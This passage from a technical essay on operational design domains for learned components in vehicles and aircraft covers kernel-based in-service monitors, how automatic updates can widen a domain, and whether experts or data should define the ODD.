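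UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Cieslik and colleagues describe the standard as goal-based and not tied to any particular technology. A safety case consists of a goal, an argument and evidence. The derived description is part of the evidence, and the five premises above roughly outline the argument needed to connect the description to the goal.

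The table shows where a derived description can help:

| Demand | Possible contribution | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| EASA: define variables, ranges and dependencies | Ranges and dependencies found in service | Variables nobody logged, and valid conditions nobody met |
| EASA: complete and representative data | A map of thinly recorded areas | Deciding which of them matter |
| EASA: expert review | A list of differences between the experts' ODD and the records | The review itself |
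| EASA: monitoring in service | A score for each moment of operation | Target values, review periods and the response |
| ISO 21448: find and reduce hazards | Unusual conditions and unintended uses to examine | Establishing which are hazardous |
| UL 4600: a safety case | One reproducible piece of evidence | The argument, and evidence of performance |

### Monitoring the domain in service

EASA wants a system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution. The system can check range from moment to moment, but it needs many records to check distribution. For example, a camera that spends a month just inside its visibility limit passes every range check, but its conditions no longer resemble those in which the maker tested it.

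A monitor based on the kernel method scales the current conditions in the same way as the original records, calculates their affinity and compares it with the threshold. This is fast enough for many uses. With 600,000 records and five variables, autoSAFE checked 10,000 conditions in 3.17 seconds, or about 0.3 milliseconds each. Using only the 512 nearest kernels halved the time but changed 3.2 per cent of the decisions at a threshold of 0.5. This shortcut can only lower an affinity, so in every changed decision it rejected a condition that the full calculation accepted.

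Affinity falls gradually with distance from the records, so Christensen and colleagues propose graded warning zones in which the system alerts its operator or reduces its functions before it reaches the boundary. But affinity doesn't indicate how soon the system will reach the boundary. Suppose the maker permits use of the lane camera only when visibility is at least 200 metres, and a driver needs 10 seconds to take over. If visibility falls by 100 metres a minute, a warning at 217 metres is early enough. If the car enters a fog bank and visibility drops from 400 to 100 metres in five seconds, visibility passes the limit after 3.3 seconds, before the driver can take over. The camera must therefore work safely for a few seconds outside its ODD, or the car must receive information about the fog bank in advance.

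A monitor can also react too quickly. If visibility hovers around 200 metres, control could pass back and forth every few seconds. A short delay prevents this and allows for brief lapses, such as the stretch of faint lane lines in SAE's example. But it also means the camera sometimes runs outside its limits on purpose.

How a system should respond depends on which boundary it has crossed. If conditions are outside the ODD of the learned part but within the operational domain of the whole system, EASA expects other functions to take over and maintain the intended behaviour. The take-off component described by Kaakai and colleagues needs this below sea level, which is outside its learned model's domain. Outside the operational domain, EASA considers the system unable to fulfil its function, so the system needs alerts and procedures that keep the operation safe.

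No monitor of this kind can respond to a variable it doesn't use. Without a measurement of the road surface, it will accept the icy bridge as readily as the wet one. The same can happen with a variable that the system does measure. In the records for the vertical collision-avoidance system, the other aircraft never climbed or descended, so its vertical rate was always zero. Christensen and colleagues left this variable out because a constant cannot distinguish one record from another. A monitor built on that region would therefore accept an encounter with an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, as long as the other values fell within the region. A simple list of ranges would have rejected it, because the minimum and maximum vertical rate would both have been zero.

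EASA also asks for monitors on the system's outputs and on its confidence in them. These monitors may detect the effects of a missing variable, but only once the effects have begun.

### How a domain can widen itself

If a developer adds every new record to the description, conditions recorded during breaches of the ODD can become permitted. Suppose the lane camera's monitor detects that visibility has fallen below 200 metres, and the driver takes over 10 seconds later. If visibility is falling at the slower rate of 100 metres a minute, it is 183 metres by then. The log now contains a record of the camera working at 183 metres, and an automatic monthly update moves the limit there. The next month's handovers end at 167 metres. After six updates the limit is 100 metres, although nobody decided to permit driving in thicker fog.

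The boundary can gradually move outward even if every driver reacts instantly. A kernel region extends slightly beyond its outermost records. If cars drive up to the new boundary, they create new outermost records, and the next region extends slightly further. The proof that the derived region converges on the true one doesn't rule this out, because it assumes records drawn from a fixed domain.

Automatic updates can also remove conditions. Suppose a two-variable region has 1,000 records with a typical gap of 1, and one isolated record differs from its nearest neighbour by 2 in some variable. The formula for kernel widths gives that record's kernel a width of 0.97 in that variable. The fleet then adds 3,000 records of ordinary driving elsewhere, which halves the typical gap. The width of the isolated kernel falls to 0.19, although nothing has changed in that part of the space. A reviewer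 therefore has to compare the whole old region with the whole new one, not just inspect the added records.

A reviewed update would keep records from outside the current ODD separate until someone has dealt with them:

1. An engineer finds out why each group of records is outside. The cause might be a sensor error, misuse, a slow handover or a real change in traffic.
2. If the maker wants to permit the condition, it tests the camera there and analyses the possible harm.
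3. Experts approve or reject the change.
4. The maker issues a numbered version of the ODD, tied to a version of the camera's software, and stores the data, settings and reasons with it.

The kernel method suits this process in that its results are repeatable, so a reviewer can trace a difference between two versions to a change in the data or settings.

The main argument for automatic widening is that review is slow. Drivers might wait months for permission to use the camera at dawn, although the condition is harmless. But a delay usually does less harm than a wrong permission, and the maker can shorten it by testing the most common conditions outside the domain first. Narrowing the domain quickly, by contrast, can prevent harm. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the construction-zone events in the San Francisco Bay Area, but took more than a month to begin returning to freeways.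 A sensible general rule is to narrow the domain immediately and widen it only after review. The narrowing must also be safe, since a car that suddenly stops on a motorway creates another hazard.

This rule fits EASA's position on learning. Issue 2 covers only models that stay frozen after approval, and EASA will not yet accept systems that keep learning in operation. Widening the domain automatically would leave the model frozen but still change what the approved system may do. EASA wants developers to collect data in service to check whether their assumptions about the ODD still hold, so a record from outside the ODD is a reason to investigate.

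### Data as a draft or as an audit

One view is that an algorithm should draft the ODD from the data and experts should correct it. The other is that experts should write the ODD first and use the data only to audit it.

The case for drafting is strongest where experts have little to go on, as with an old system that never had an adequate ODD. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) argues that developers have no further guidance on how to define the domains that EASA requires, and presents a framework for doing so. Christensen is its corresponding author, so researchers can evidently work on both approaches without treating them as rivals.

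Rabe favours the audit. In his process, a team describes the intended conditions in words, breaks the description into dimensions such as road type and weather, and turns it into a formal set of scenarios. The team then compares a dataset with those scenarios, removes records it doesn't need and collects more where there are too few. He proposes checking whether every scenario has data, whether it has enough, and whether the distribution is unbiased.

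The best argument for this order is that it keeps the ODD independent of the data. If experts list rain and the log has none, the audit finds a gap. The audit would miss that gap if an algorithm had drafted the ODD from the same log, because rain would be missing from both. Christensen and colleagues accept a version of this point, writing that their method cannot by itself establish that the final ODD is appropriate without an independent account of which conditions belong to it.

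An audit can also discard evidence that the experts were wrong. Rabe removes combinations that make no sense, and gives the example of a car crossing a two-lane highway. This is unlikely, but it could happen if a driver made an illegal U-turn. If a record of it exists, the team might discard it as irrelevant to the ODD. A team should therefore examine the records that don't fit before it removes them. Rabe's proposal is a dissertation plan, and trials on three public driving datasets are among its next steps, so it is too early to say how well the process works.

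The audit seems the better default, because reviewers are more likely to overlook a condition missing from a draft than one that a colleague has listed but the data lack. Ideally, experts would write their ODD before seeing the derived description, and the team would then compare the two. Conditions listed only by the experts need tests or more data, while those found only in the log may be misuse, errors or something the experts forgot. The team still needs evidence of how the system performs in the conditions that appear in both.

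For an old system with no written ODD, drafting one from data may be the only practical way to start. The developer can recover some independence by auditing the draft against records from another fleet or season, and by asking experts to list hazards before they read the draft.
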